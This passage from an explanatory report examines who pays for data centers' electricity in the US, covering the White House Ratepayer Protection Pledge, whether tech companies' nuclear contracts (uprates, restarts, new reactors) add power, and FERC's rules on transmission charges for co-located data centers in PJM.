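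Incremental pricing works less well in a market state. A newcomer there that pays $40 for its own supply can still raise the market price for everyone else unless that supply comes online when its demand does. Bowring therefore asks for new generation as well as payment.

### Harms outside the bill

Environmental groups point out that data centers can cause harm that isn't included in electricity bills. The owner of a gas plant pays for fuel, equipment and staff, but in most US states pays nothing for the carbon dioxide the plant emits. Economists call such harm an externality and usually recommend charging for it, so that the price of polluting power includes the harm it causes.

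Rules that make data centers bring their own generation could increase this harm, since gas is often the quickest to get. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, says enough gas plants are planned to expand the current US fleet by nearly 50 percent, according to Latitude Media's *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug*. Like the consumer advocates, Jeremy Fisher, one of the group's advisers, wants technology companies to pay "every penny of their energy infrastructure costs." He also wants them to supply their data centers with clean energy, which the group considers cheaper and less risky than gas.

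If power plants for data centers burn much more natural gas, households that heat with gas may pay more for it, even if their electricity rates don't change. In Heatmap's *Electricity Isn't the Only Thing Getting More Expensive Because of AI* (2026), two energy experts called for a pledge to protect natural gas customers.

A data center's owner could fairly object that a factory or a house supplied by the same gas plant doesn't pay for its carbon either. A charge on all emissions, rather than on data centers alone, would meet that objection. Companies already accept responsibility for some harms. Microsoft promises to return more water than it withdraws in the districts where it operates, and is funding more than $25 million of water and sewer improvements near a data center in Leesburg, Virginia.

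These harms matter politically. In a Gallup poll that Klaus and MacCarthy cite, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers. Half of the opponents mentioned the effect on resources, and only 15 percent mentioned utility bills or energy costs, so even fully solving the cost problem might leave much of the opposition in place. People express more concern about bills when pollsters ask about them directly. In an AP-NORC poll reported in ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (2026), nearly two-thirds of Americans were extremely or very concerned about the effect of data centers on energy prices.

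### The White House pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They made five commitments:

- to build, bring or buy the generation that their new demand requires, from "new or otherwise additive power plants," and pay its full cost
- to pay for all the power lines and upgrades their data centers need
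- to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them "whether they use the electricity or not"
- to hire and train local workers
- to work with grid operators and, whenever possible, make their backup generators available during shortages

President Trump's accompanying *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (White House, 2026) contains a stronger promise, in which the companies "guarantee" that their data centers' energy needs will not raise household electricity costs. A company could keep all five commitments and still break that guarantee, because none of them covers the price households pay for power from existing plants. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep their promise under PJM's current rules, and RAP expects them to have difficulty in the region's market states.

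The commitments are also vague about several things that affect their cost. Abe Silverman, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, noted that they might be meant to put customers back where they would have been without the data center boom, or might exempt all existing data centers. The text does not define "otherwise additive," say what kind of power plant qualifies, or set any dates. A company that opened a data center in 2027 could count a reactor upgrade that finished in 2032, and for five years the data center would draw on the same supply as everyone else.

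Nobody can enforce the pledge as it stands. Nick Zenkin, an analyst at Latitude Media's research arm, said that FERC lacks the authority and that state commissions could write the terms into their tariffs, but "nothing in the pledge requires them to." The law firm Perkins Coie calls it a "purely voluntary framework." Some companies may also be unable to do what they promised, because business customers in regulated states usually cannot choose their power supplier. *State utility laws are the primary barrier*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues for giving them that choice.

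The Trump administration has responded by collecting more signatures. In July 2026 it announced that 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, had joined (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*). By November the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page listed more than 300 organizations and presented their breadth as an answer to doubts about enforcement. Wider support could make it easier for a state commission to adopt strict rules, but the pledge is still voluntary. All 23 governors were Republicans, so the July list left out Virginia, Pennsylvania, Illinois and New Jersey, which have Democratic governors and are among the PJM states where the dispute matters most.

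Companies have signed several nuclear deals since March. Google's and Amazon's contracts with Constellation fit the commitment to new supply. Oracle's is harder to judge because it will buy output from Point Beach, an existing plant in Wisconsin, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). The pledge is also hard to credit for any of these deals, since Microsoft had already agreed in 2024 to buy the output of the reopened Three Mile Island reactor. Brian Janous, Microsoft's former head of energy, dismissed such promises as "meaningless because data centers have been paying their own way from day one."

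Congress has considered turning the pledge into law. In September 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. The bill would require state regulators to consider a standard under which utilities charge data centers the full cost of the new power and transmission upgrades they need, but regulators could reject the standard. The data center industry still objected to late changes (Davidson, 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*). The research firm ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing, and did not expect the Senate to pass it before the November elections (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

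That leaves the states, whose record is mixed. Virginia's regulators ordered minimum payments from very large customers in November 2025, months before the pledge. In 2026, Georgia's legislature considered but did not pass a bill that would have stopped utilities from passing data centers' electricity costs to other customers. How a company responds when a state proposes a binding rule may be the best evidence of its sincerity. Microsoft supports a proposed rate in Wisconsin that would charge very large customers the cost of serving them. In California, Matthew Freedman of the Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, told Boak and Daly that companies signing the pledge were opposing state legislation to make them "deliver on their promises."

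### What divides them

Five questions separate the four positions:

1. Do the technology companies' contracts add power that would not otherwise exist?
2. Who pays for the grid, including lines that serve a data center and its neighbors alike?
3. Who pays for capacity when new demand raises the price of plants that are already running?
4. Who bears the risk if a reactor goes over budget or a data center never opens?
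5. Should the price of electricity include harms, such as carbon emissions, that fall on people outside the transaction?

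## Whether a nuclear contract adds power to the grid

A contract has additionality if it causes power to exist that otherwise would not. A technology company can buy power from a nuclear reactor that is already running, from an upgrade that raises a reactor's output (an uprate), from a closed plant that its owner reopens, or from a reactor that nobody has built yet. Announcements often combine two of these sources in one figure, and the share of the power that is new ranges from none to all.

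About a quarter of the 3,590 MW in Google's October 2026 deal with Constellation is new power. Upgrades are due to add 890 MW between 2028 and 2032, and Google will also buy 2,700 MW that Constellation's plants already produce, for 15 years, according to Knapp (2026), in *Google, Constellation strike 20-year nuclear power deal*.

### Output of a running plant

A contract for a nuclear plant's existing output does not change how the plant runs. Reactors cost a lot to build and little to fuel, so their owners already run them at full power whenever they can. Constellation's fleet produced 93 percent of its maximum output in the second quarter of 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026), so a new buyer cannot make it produce much more. The contract changes who pays the owner, at what price, and who may claim the carbon-free electricity.

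Suppose a region uses 10 GW on average and gets 3 GW from reactors and 7 GW from gas plants. A new 1 GW data center signs a contract for a third of the reactors' output. The reactors were already at full power, so the gas plants have to produce 8 GW. The data center's owner can report using carbon-free electricity, while the nuclear share left for the region's other customers falls from 30 to 20 percent. Emissions rise by about 3.5 million tons a year, the same as they would without the contract.

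A contract gives the reactor's owner a steady price, and usually a higher one. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, estimates that running a US reactor costs about $32 per MWh on average, including fuel and upkeep. Energy in PJM averaged about $34 per MWh in 2024, and the capacity price for the year starting in June 2027 adds about $14, so a reactor there can earn around $48 without a contract. Amazon is paying around $18 billion for 1.9 GW from the Susquehanna plant until 2042, according to Energy Digital (2026). That is nearly $70 per MWh if Amazon takes the full amount from the start, and more if its purchases build up gradually. On Google's 2,700 MW, every $10 per MWh above the market price would bring Constellation about $218 million a year.

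Most of the power Constellation sells through such contracts comes from existing capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, it signed contracts for roughly 920 MW, starting between 2029 and 2032, and all but 30 MW will come from its plants' current capacity. Chief executive Joe Dominguez told investors that existing plants would be the "bedrock" of the early data economy because data centers would otherwise have to wait for new plants before they could connect.

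Oracle's commitment at Point Beach, a two-reactor plant in Wisconsin, adds no power either, but it could still lower other customers' bills. Oracle would subscribe to part of the plant's output and, by its own account, absorb about $300 million of rising energy costs that would otherwise reach more than a million utility customers, World Nuclear News reports. Wisconsin's utility commission has to approve the arrangement. If Oracle's figure is right, the contract would benefit other customers without adding power, so whether a contract adds power is a separate question from whether it is fair to other customers.

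Google has bought existing output in Europe too. Its contract with the Finnish utility Fortum covers up to half of the Loviisa plant's output, or about 500 MW, and Fortum says the money will support uprates and operation until 2050. Finland's government had already licensed the plant in 2023 to run until 2050, so the uprates can more plausibly be counted as new power than the continued operation can.

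### Uprates

A reactor's license limits how much heat its core may produce, and the plant turns about a third of that heat into electricity. An owner can raise the plant's electrical output by installing better turbines and generators, which get more electricity from the same heat, or by getting permission to produce more heat.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, sorts the second kind of change into three categories by size, according to Nuclear News' *Constellation, Walmart sign PPA for Dresden* (2026). An increase of less than 2 percent usually comes from better instruments. Operators cannot measure a core's heat perfectly, so they run slightly below the safety limit, and a more accurate meter lets them run closer to it. An increase of 2 to 7 percent uses margin in the original design. Anything above 7 percent is an "extended" uprate, which usually requires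 the owner to replace major equipment such as turbines, pumps and transformers.

Google's uprates average roughly 7 percent of the output of a typical large reactor. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, which Constellation co-owns with the utility PSEG, the work will add an estimated 97 MW. Owners do most of the work during refueling shutdowns, so upgrading all 11 reactors takes several years. The added power uses the plants' existing grid connections, which avoids the years a new plant can spend waiting for one.

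The larger uprates still need the NRC's approval. In June 2026 the agency's calendar listed one application from Constellation for an extended uprate, expected at the end of the year, and four for the smallest kind of uprate, expected in 2027. Eleven reactors would need more applications than that if each had to produce more heat, but some of the gains may come from turbines alone.

Without Google, Constellation probably would have hesitated to do the work at market prices. The cost estimated earlier, $61 per MWh before fuel and operation, is well above the $48 a reactor can earn in the market. If the uprates qualify for the 30 percent federal investment tax credit, the cost falls to about $43, and fuel brings it back to around $48. An investor who expected only to break even over 20 years of uncertain prices might well have put off the decision. A long contract at a higher price removes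 most of that uncertainty, so Google can fairly claim much of the credit for the 890 MW, although taxpayers would share it if the uprates receive the tax credit.

It is harder to tell whether Amazon's contract for Calvert Cliffs in Maryland adds power. Amazon will buy 690 MW for 20 years, including 190 MW from uprates due between 2030 and 2032, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026). Constellation says the contract makes the uprates possible. But it had outlined the same uprates, along with 20 more years of operation, in November 2025, ten months before Amazon signed. That outline did not commit Constellation to spending the money, and the company may have published it partly to attract a buyer.

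Constellation says the investment at Calvert Cliffs is $3 billion. Adding 190 MW would cost only about $920 million at the cost per megawatt of Google's uprates. The rest may go toward renewing the licenses and replacing worn equipment. If so, most of Amazon's money will pay to keep the plant running after its current licenses end in 2034 and 2036.

Meta's January 2026 agreements with Vistra, another large owner of power plants, cover 2,609 MW at three plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Of this, 433 MW is new power from uprates. Vistra (2026) calls these the largest uprates that any corporate customer has supported in the United States, though Google's deal has since overtaken them. Vistra expects the first uprate in 2031 and one more each year until 2034, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*, but it planned to begin selling Meta the existing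 output of the Perry plant in December 2026. On that schedule, Meta will buy only power that the grid already had for about four years.

The share of new power is even smaller in two other contracts. Meta will buy 1,121 MW from the Clinton plant in Illinois starting in June 2027, and 30 MW of that comes from an uprate. Walmart will buy 176 MW for a distribution center from the Dresden plant, also in Illinois, and the deal will help pay for a 30 MW uprate there. Nuclear News reports that Constellation had already planned that uprate but had not announced it.

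### Restarts

A restart can add a whole reactor's output to today's grid. The owner has to inspect and repair the idle plant, buy fuel, hire and train operators, and get the NRC's permission to run it again, but this costs much less than building a reactor. Industrial Info Resources' *Constellation's Deal with Google to Boost Nuclear Capacity* attributes about $1.6 billion of projects to Constellation's restart, or around $1.9 million per megawatt, compared with $4.8 million per megawatt for Google's uprates.

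That restart is at Three Mile Island, where Microsoft will buy the output of a reactor, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, for 20 years. Gravel2Gavel's *Data Center Project Tracker* (2026), from a law firm's blog, puts the price at about $100 per MWh, so 835 MW would bring Constellation about $670 million a year. The company closed the reactor for economic reasons in 2019, and a price around twice the current market price convincingly explains why it would reopen it. Of the contracts for large amounts of power, this one has the strongest claim to adding power the grid would not otherwise have.

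Crane has not restarted, but Constellation expects it to in the second half of 2027, earlier than the mid-2028 date the tracker still listed in May 2026. The NRC finished its environmental review in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Constellation has asked for an exemption and three license changes that would let the reactor run until April 2034, and says it will seek an extension to 2054. Without that extension, the plant would supply Microsoft for only about seven of the contract's 20 years.

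The grid connection was another obstacle. PJM agreed that Crane could reconnect in 2027 but found that the power lines needed to deliver all its output safely might not be ready until after 2030. A plant can sell capacity in PJM only up to its capacity interconnection rights, which reflect how much power the lines can carry away from it when the grid is strained. Constellation therefore asked to move 760 MW of these rights to Crane from two units at Eddystone, a gas- and oil-burning plant near Philadelphia. FERC approved the request on June 1, 2026, finding that the transfer could let Crane run at full output before the end of 2030 without harming others, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

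How much power Crane adds depends on what would otherwise have happened to Eddystone's two units. Constellation had planned to close them in 2025, but the US energy secretary ordered them to stay open to protect the grid's reliability. After the transfer, they can still generate electricity but can no longer sell capacity in PJM's auctions. If they would otherwise have closed as planned, Crane adds its full 835 MW. If they would have kept the right to sell capacity, Crane adds the same energy but little capacity, because its capacity mostly replaces theirs.

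Google's contract supports the restart of Duane Arnold, a 615 MW plant in Iowa that closed in 2020. Its owner, NextEra, plans to have it running in the first quarter of 2029. All of its output would be new to the grid, as at Crane.

Palisades in Michigan, an 800 MW plant that closed in 2022, is reopening without a technology company as its main customer. Its owner, Holtec, has long-term contracts with rural electric cooperatives and a federal loan. The NRC cleared it to return to operating status in August 2025, but Holtec missed its target of restarting that year, and in 2026 the Associated Press still counted it among the closed plants the country was trying to revive. Palisades weakens the argument that only technology companies can finance a restart, although public money provided some of the financial support there that Microsoft's contract provides at Crane.

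### New reactors

A new reactor adds to the power supply, but many of the agreements commit the buyer to little. Since the 1990s, US companies have built only two reactors from the ground up, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, according to Latitude Media's *Google backs restart of NextEra's defunct Iowa nuclear plant*. Before a new plant can sell power, its developer normally needs a site, a construction permit from the NRC, money to build, fuel and an operating license. A technology company and a developer can sign an agreement before any of these are in place.

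Google's project with Kairos Power, a California startup, has gone furthest. *Our first advanced nuclear reactor project with Kairos Power* (Corio, 2025) describes a 50 MW plant called Hermes 2 in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Starting in 2030, it would supply the grid around Google's data centers in Tennessee and Alabama. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, has agreed to buy the electricity. The NRC authorized construction of an earlier version in 2024, but Kairos will need a separate license to operate it. The other 450 MW of Google's 500 MW agreement depends on plants that would follow.

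Google also has an agreement with a developer on three advanced nuclear projects, according to Fox Business' *Google signs deal with nuclear developer*. Google is providing early money for sites and permits and would have the option to buy the power later.

Amazon's main project is Cascade, a plant of up to 12 small reactors that the public power agency Energy Northwest plans near Richland, Washington. According to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026), Amazon has agreed to fund early development and has the right, but no obligation, to buy power from the first four reactors, 320 MW in all. At the end of November 2026 the NRC had received no application for a construction permit, and nobody had announced a price, a delivery date or a decision to build.

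The reactor's designer, X-energy, has told its investors that the project depends on Amazon's development money, some of which Amazon pays only when the work meets milestones. The reactor also needs uranium enriched to as much as 15.5 percent, which is available only in limited quantities worldwide. Today's large reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent. Amazon's larger goal is to have more than 5 GW of X-energy reactors by 2039.

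Meta has announced the largest total. Its agreements with Vistra and two reactor developers, TerraPower and Oklo, could supply up to 6.6 GW by 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*. Vistra accounts for 2.6 GW of that, and the other 4 GW or so would have to come from reactors that have not been built, including up to eight from TerraPower. Meta's money can help the developers obtain permits and order parts. But a right to buy from a future reactor costs much less than a promise to pay for its output, and for now this unbuilt capacity should be counted separately from Crane's.

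### Whether running plants need the contracts

The owners' best reply to the complaint that they are selling existing output is that it might have ended without the contracts. TechRadar's *Meta basically just bought a nuclear power plant* reports that when Meta signed for Clinton, it said keeping a plant open has "the same positive effect as adding new clean energy to the grid." That is correct for a plant that would otherwise close. If Clinton had been certain to shut in 2027, Meta's contract would have added 1,121 MW rather than 30 MW.

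Recent history gives the argument some support. Constellation's predecessor planned to close Clinton in 2017 after years of losses, but kept it open when Illinois made electricity customers pay for the plant's carbon-free output. Vistra says its three plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania were headed for retirement as recently as 2020. Crane closed in 2019. In those years cheap gas kept electricity prices low, and PJM's capacity auctions paid much less than they do now.

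Clinton is the most plausible example today. Its state subsidy ends in mid-2027, when Meta's payments begin, and Constellation (2025) says the contract "essentially replaces" the subsidy. Axios' *Meta goes nuclear to power AI with clean electrons* (2025) reported that the plant had been due to retire in 2027, but Constellation's announcement mentions only a closure planned for 2017. The plant's license ran until April 2027, but Constellation had applied for a 20-year renewal in 2024, the year before it signed with Meta, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta, Constellation sign 20-year clean power deal*. An owner might apply to keep its options open, but the application suggests that Constellation had not decided to close the plant.

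Federal law also protects these plants. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created a tax credit for existing reactors, worth up to $15 per MWh through 2032. The credit shrinks as a plant's revenue rises above $25 per MWh and disappears at about $44, before adjustments for inflation. A reactor that earns $25 per MWh in the market therefore receives about $40 in total, which is more than the average reactor costs to run. Constellation's chief executive has said that the credit could help extend the life of reactors to 80 years, according to a headline in RTO Insider's *Nuclear Power*. This suggests that existing reactors don't need technology companies' money in the next few years.

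A separate Illinois program for three other plants, Braidwood, Byron and Dresden, also ends in 2027. It works like a contract for differences with electricity customers as the buyer, so at present prices its end is more of a loss to customers than to Constellation.

*Constellation Energy Corp* (2026), a report by student analysts at the University of Iowa, forecasts that sales in Constellation's Mid-Atlantic business will grow from $7.1 billion in 2026 to $23.1 billion in 2035. It lists record capacity prices in PJM as the first reason, ahead of the Microsoft contract. The forecast may be far too high, but the fleet it describes is in no danger of closing.

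Costs at individual plants differ from these averages. A site with one reactor costs more per MWh to run than a site with two, because it needs nearly as many guards, engineers and managers. Clinton, Perry and Davis-Besse, the plants whose existing output Meta is buying, each have a single reactor, so Meta's claim to be keeping plants open is stronger than most such claims. It is still not very strong for Perry and Davis-Besse, the two Ohio plants, because Vistra bought them in 2024 without a contract from Meta.

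Additionality can also depend on how likely a plant was to close without the contract. If Clinton had a 25 percent chance of closing without Meta, the contract adds, on average, the 30 MW uprate plus a quarter of the existing 1,091 MW, or about 300 MW. At a 5 percent chance, it adds about 85 MW. Nobody outside Constellation knows the true probability, and the company has an interest in a high one. It cites an estimate by the consulting firm Brattle that closing Clinton would add 34 million tons of carbon emissions over 20 years, but that estimate doesn't address how likely closure was.

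Most of the other plants seem unlikely to have closed without a contract. The NRC renewed Dresden's licenses to 2049 and 2051 in December 2025, six months before Walmart signed. Constellation says Google's 2,700 MW contract will keep existing plants "economically viable," but they already are at recent PJM prices.

The claim becomes more credible for later years. The tax credit expires at the end of 2032, Calvert Cliffs' first license ends in 2034, and low gas prices or a collapse in data center demand could bring back the conditions of 2017. An owner deciding now whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an aging plant has to consider the risk of low power prices in the 2040s, and a 20-year contract covers much of that risk. So a contract for existing output may well add power in 2040 but none in 2028, when the data center that prompted it will already be running.

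### Who replaces the power

Critics of these contracts say that when a technology company buys the output of existing plants, someone else has to replace it. Joseph Bowring, PJM's market monitor, makes a version of this argument when he asks data centers to bring new generation. The example of the region with 3 GW of nuclear power supports the critics, except that the new demand causes the shortage whether or not the data center signs a contract. The critics can fairly say that the contract does nothing to fix the shortage, even though it lets the buyer describe its electricity as carbon-free.

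The contract also leaves fewer megawatts for a utility or city that wanted a 15-year fixed price from the same reactors, and those buyers now have to compete with companies for which an extra $30 per MWh is a small expense.

Dominguez responds that if each data center had to wait for its own power plant, the United States would build very few data centers and lose ground to China. Existing plants may be the fastest source of power, but prices could still rise for everyone else. That speed also depends on the grid having power to spare, which PJM increasingly lacks.

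A buyer of existing output may indirectly bring about new supply. Google's purchase of 2,700 MW could have made Constellation more willing to build the 890 MW, since the company negotiated both together. In November 2026 Constellation began offering contracts that combine existing output with new batteries, generation and payments to customers who cut their use at busy times, according to Martucci (2026), in *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates*. Batteries only store energy, so they add none over a full day, but they do add capacity in the few hours when PJM is most short of it. Such contracts would partly answer the critics' objection if the new equipment opens when the data center does.

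Technology companies have contracts for about 2.3 GW of new nuclear power in PJM: 890 MW for Google, 835 MW for Microsoft, 433 MW for Meta from Vistra and 190 MW for Amazon. Even if all of it arrived by 2030, it would meet less than a tenth of the growth that PJM expects from data centers by then, and all of Meta's share and part of Google's and Amazon's will come later. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* says the country as a whole will need new and restarted reactors as well as uprates.

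The table leaves out Oracle's subscription at Point Beach, which adds no power, and Google's share of Loviisa, which is outside the United States. It includes Google's support for 96 MW of uprates at the Vogtle and Hatch plants in Georgia. In the seven deals listed above the total row, 32 percent of the power is new. Without the two restarts, the share is 20 percent.

| Buyer and plant | Total MW | New MW | New MW delivered by early December 2026 |
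|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 11 Constellation reactors and existing fleet | 3,590 | 890 | 0 (first due in 2028) |
| Meta, Vistra's three plants | 2,609 | 433 | 0 (first due in 2031) |
| Meta, Clinton | 1,121 | 30 | 0 (contract starts in June 2027) |
| Microsoft, Crane restart | 835 | 835 | 0 (due in late 2027) |
| Amazon, Calvert Cliffs | 690 | 190 | 0 (first due in 2030) |
| Google, Duane Arnold restart | 615 | 615 | 0 (due in early 2029) |
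| Google, Vogtle and Hatch | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9,556** | **3,089** | **0** |
| *Not in the total:* Google, Kairos Power | up to 500 | up to 500 | 0 (first 50 MW due in 2030) |
| *Not in the total:* Amazon, Cascade | right to buy 320 | 320 | 0 (no permit application) |
| *Not in the total:* Meta, TerraPower and Oklo | up to about 4,000 | up to about 4,000 | 0 |

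## Who pays for power lines and backup

A data center beside a reactor usually keeps a link to the rest of the grid, because reactors stop for refueling and occasionally fail. The first major dispute over what such a data center should pay for that link concerned the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

### Susquehanna

In March 2024 Amazon paid $650 million for a data center campus that Talen Energy had developed next to the plant. Talen's connection agreement with PJM already let it supply up to 300 MW directly to the campus, and in June PJM asked FERC to approve a revised agreement that raised the limit to 480 MW. The agreement barred the data center from drawing power from the transmission grid, so the parties did not count it as a grid customer, and it would have paid no transmission charges.

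American Electric Power and Exelon, which own utilities and power lines across PJM, objected that the data center would still depend on the grid. They estimated that the arrangement could shift up to $140 million a year to other customers. That is about $290,000 for each of the 480 MW, several times what PJM's customers pay on average for transmission. The estimate presumably included other charges too and is best read as an upper limit. Talen rejected the estimate, arguing that a customer that takes nothing from the grid imposes no costs on others. Both sides had money at stake, since the utilities collect the charges that Amazon would have avoided.

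FERC rejected the revised agreement in November 2024 by two votes to one. Connection agreements in PJM follow a standard form, and anyone who wants different terms has to show why a particular site needs them. FERC found that PJM had not done so, and questioned whether PJM would offer the same terms to other plants in the same position. It did not decide whether the $140 million estimate was right, or what a co-located data center should pay. Chairman Willie Phillips dissented, arguing that the rejection would harm reliability and national security.

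Amazon and Talen rewrote the deal in June 2025. Talen now sells the power as a retail supplier, the local utility, PPL Electric, delivers it over the grid, and Amazon pays for delivery. The companies planned to move the original 300 MW to this arrangement in spring 2026. Avoiding the transmission charge was evidently not essential to the deal, since the contract also grew to 1,920 MW, four times the amount FERC had refused. At an illustrative $60,000 per megawatt a year, transmission for that much power would cost about $115 million a year, roughly a tenth of what Amazon would pay Talen for the energy.

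### What a data center takes from the grid when it draws no power

FERC took up the general question in February 2025 by ordering PJM to defend or change its co-location rules. It combined the case with a complaint against PJM by Constellation, which also wanted to serve data centers directly from its reactors. FERC issued its decision, *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), that December.

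In that order FERC found that a co-located data center uses the grid even when it draws no power from it. The plant and the data center run in step with the grid's alternating current, at 60 cycles per second. When the computers' demand jumps or falls, other power plants adjust their output to keep the frequency steady, a service called regulation. After a widespread blackout, the data center relies on plants that can restart without outside power, a service called black start. PJM told FERC that a nuclear plant and its data center could not run as an independent microgrid. Even Constellation accepted that charges for regulation and black start might be appropriate.

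FERC therefore requires a plant owner who serves a co-located data center to name a customer that will buy transmission service for the data center. That customer can be the data center's owner or a company set up for the purpose. A plant owner who doesn't name one must disconnect both the plant and the data center from the grid.

### The new transmission services

The utilities that own PJM's lines wanted every co-located data center to buy full network service. Constellation argued that this would force PJM to build lines that flexible customers didn't need. FERC kept network service as one option, ordered PJM to create three others, and left their prices and terms to a later decision. It settled many of those prices and terms in June 2026, in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026).

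| Service | What the data center may draw | What PJM provides for | Transmission charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network service | its full demand at any time | lines and capacity for the full demand | the network rate on the full demand |
| Interim network service | power when the grid can spare it, until the necessary upgrades are finished | upgrades for the full demand, but no capacity yet | the network rate |
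| Firm contract demand | a fixed amount at any time | lines and capacity for that amount | a rate derived from the network rate, on that amount |
| Non-firm contract demand | a chosen amount when the grid can spare it | no new lines or capacity | a lower rate, on the amount reserved |

A customer can combine firm and non-firm contract demand, but it can't combine either with network service. Whatever it chooses, it also pays for regulation and black start based on the data center's full demand, and for administration and the cost of relieving congestion on the lines.

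FERC bases the network charge on full demand to stop customers from avoiding their share. A data center that paid only for its net use could run its own generator in the few hours that set the charge and rely on the grid for the rest of the year. Because the wait for a connection is long, the interim stage lets a data center start before the upgrades are finished, but PJM may interrupt its supply. PJM wanted this stage to last until the region also had enough power plants, but FERC limited it to the time needed to finish the lines.

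The June order also stops customers from choosing firm service only in years when it looks cheap. A customer that takes it can't switch to non-firm service for five years and must give 42 months' notice to end it, because PJM buys capacity years ahead. PJM wanted to sell non-firm service only while the neighboring plant was out of operation. FERC refused, so the service must be available on any day when the lines have room (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026, *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part*).

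### When an existing plant leaves the grid

An existing reactor helps keep the surrounding grid stable, and lines and transformers elsewhere may overload if it stops supplying its neighbors. In a statement supporting FERC's December order, Commissioner David Rosner explained that an existing plant cannot withdraw capacity to serve a co-located data center until every transmission upgrade needed for reliability is in service. The plant's owner, not other customers, pays the full cost of those upgrades, though it will presumably try to recover the money from the technology company.

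If a reactor's owner moves 500 MW from the grid to a data center, the rule makes the owner pay for the upgrades that keep the grid reliable, but not for new power plants to replace the 500 MW. So other customers may still pay more for capacity.

### Rosner's case and Chang's warning

Rosner's main argument for the orders is that they avoid unnecessary construction. He gives the example of a 1,000 MW data center beside a new 900 MW generator. Under the old rules, PJM would have planned lines and capacity for all 1,000 MW. Under the new rules, the data center can buy 100 MW of firm service, and PJM plans for only that amount. Similarly, a new 1,000 MW plant that supplies 900 MW to its neighbor needs a grid connection for only 100 MW, so it should need fewer upgrades and start sooner.

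Commissioner Judy Chang voted for the December order but warned that a data center could choose a tiny amount of service, or none, and contribute almost nothing to the grid. It would still pay for regulation and black start, but she called those charges "nearly inconsequential." The charges averaged about $207 million across PJM in the first nine months of 2024 and 2025, compared with $10.81 billion for transmission. At that ratio, a data center that would owe $60 million for full network service would pay only about $1.1 million. Chang wanted a minimum charge that covered at least a fair share of operating and maintaining the grid, and perhaps some of the cost of building it.

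In June 2026 FERC decided that it lacked the evidence to justify or calculate such a charge. It will instead require PJM to report each year on who uses the services and how much they pay. In a second statement published with the order, Chang accepted this approach and said she was ready to act if costs did shift to other customers. But in the meantime developers will sign long contracts assuming there is no minimum charge, and FERC may then hesitate to impose one on them. It has already let some customers keep terms from PJM's older rules for on-site generators, even though it found those terms unreasonable.

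Chang also pointed out that the orders may not help in states where the local utility has a monopoly on retail sales.

### A worked example

Suppose a 1,000 MW data center sits beside a reactor, and network service costs $60,000 per megawatt a year. This illustrative price is modest, since nine months of PJM's transmission costs come to about $65,000 per megawatt of its record peak. Full network service would cost the data center $60 million a year. Buying 200 MW of firm contract demand instead would cost $12 million, saving $48 million.

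If the reactor stopped without warning, the data center could count on only 200 MW from the grid. Its owner would have to shut down the other 800 MW of equipment almost at once, unless on-site batteries or generators could keep it running. Using Epoch AI's figure of $900,000 an hour for a full gigawatt, each hour with 800 MW idle would waste around $720,000. The annual saving would cover 67 such hours. A month-long refueling shutdown would waste more than $500 million.

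No owner would accept that, so a data center on this plan also needs non-firm service for the refueling shutdowns. Plant operators usually schedule these in spring or fall, when the grid has power to spare. Even at the full firm rate, a month of service for 800 MW would cost about $4 million, if PJM sells it by the month. A reactor could still fail suddenly on a hot afternoon, when non-firm customers are among the first PJM cuts off. Backup generators or flexible computing would have to cover those hours.

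Whether the $48 million is a real saving depends on what PJM would have built to provide full service. In a hypothetical example, other customers in the area draw 10,000 MW and the area's existing lines cost $600 million a year.

| Case | Annual cost of lines | Data center pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $600 million | – | $600 million |
| Full service, existing lines have room | $600 million | $55 million | $545 million |
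| Full service, new lines cost $100 million a year | $700 million | $64 million | $636 million |
| 200 MW of firm service, no new lines | $600 million | $12 million | $588 million |

The data center's bill for full service differs a little from $60 million because the rate changes as demand and costs grow. If full service would have required the new lines, the smaller contract leaves other customers $48 million a year better off. If the existing lines had room, the contract avoids no construction, and other customers pay $43 million more than they would if the data center bought full service. Other customers break even if the new lines would cost about $47 million a year.

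Supporters of the contract can reply that other customers pay $12 million less than if the data center had never come. That is true if the data center is new and the grid has room to spare. But if an existing network customer moves its computers behind a reactor's connection, other customers lose a contribution they already had. The same discount everywhere would be fair in some places and too generous in others. Setting a fair discount for each place depends largely on how accurately PJM can tell which places are short of lines.

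### Generators on the customer's own site

The same problem arises when a data center has its own gas turbines. PJM's old rules let the local utility subtract the output of on-site generators from its customers' demand before calculating transmission charges, a practice called netting. The rules set no limit on how much could be subtracted at any one site. PJM told FERC that it had designed them for much smaller customers, such as "a warehouse with solar panels." PJM had to serve a site's full demand if the generators failed, but did not count that full demand when planning lines and capacity.

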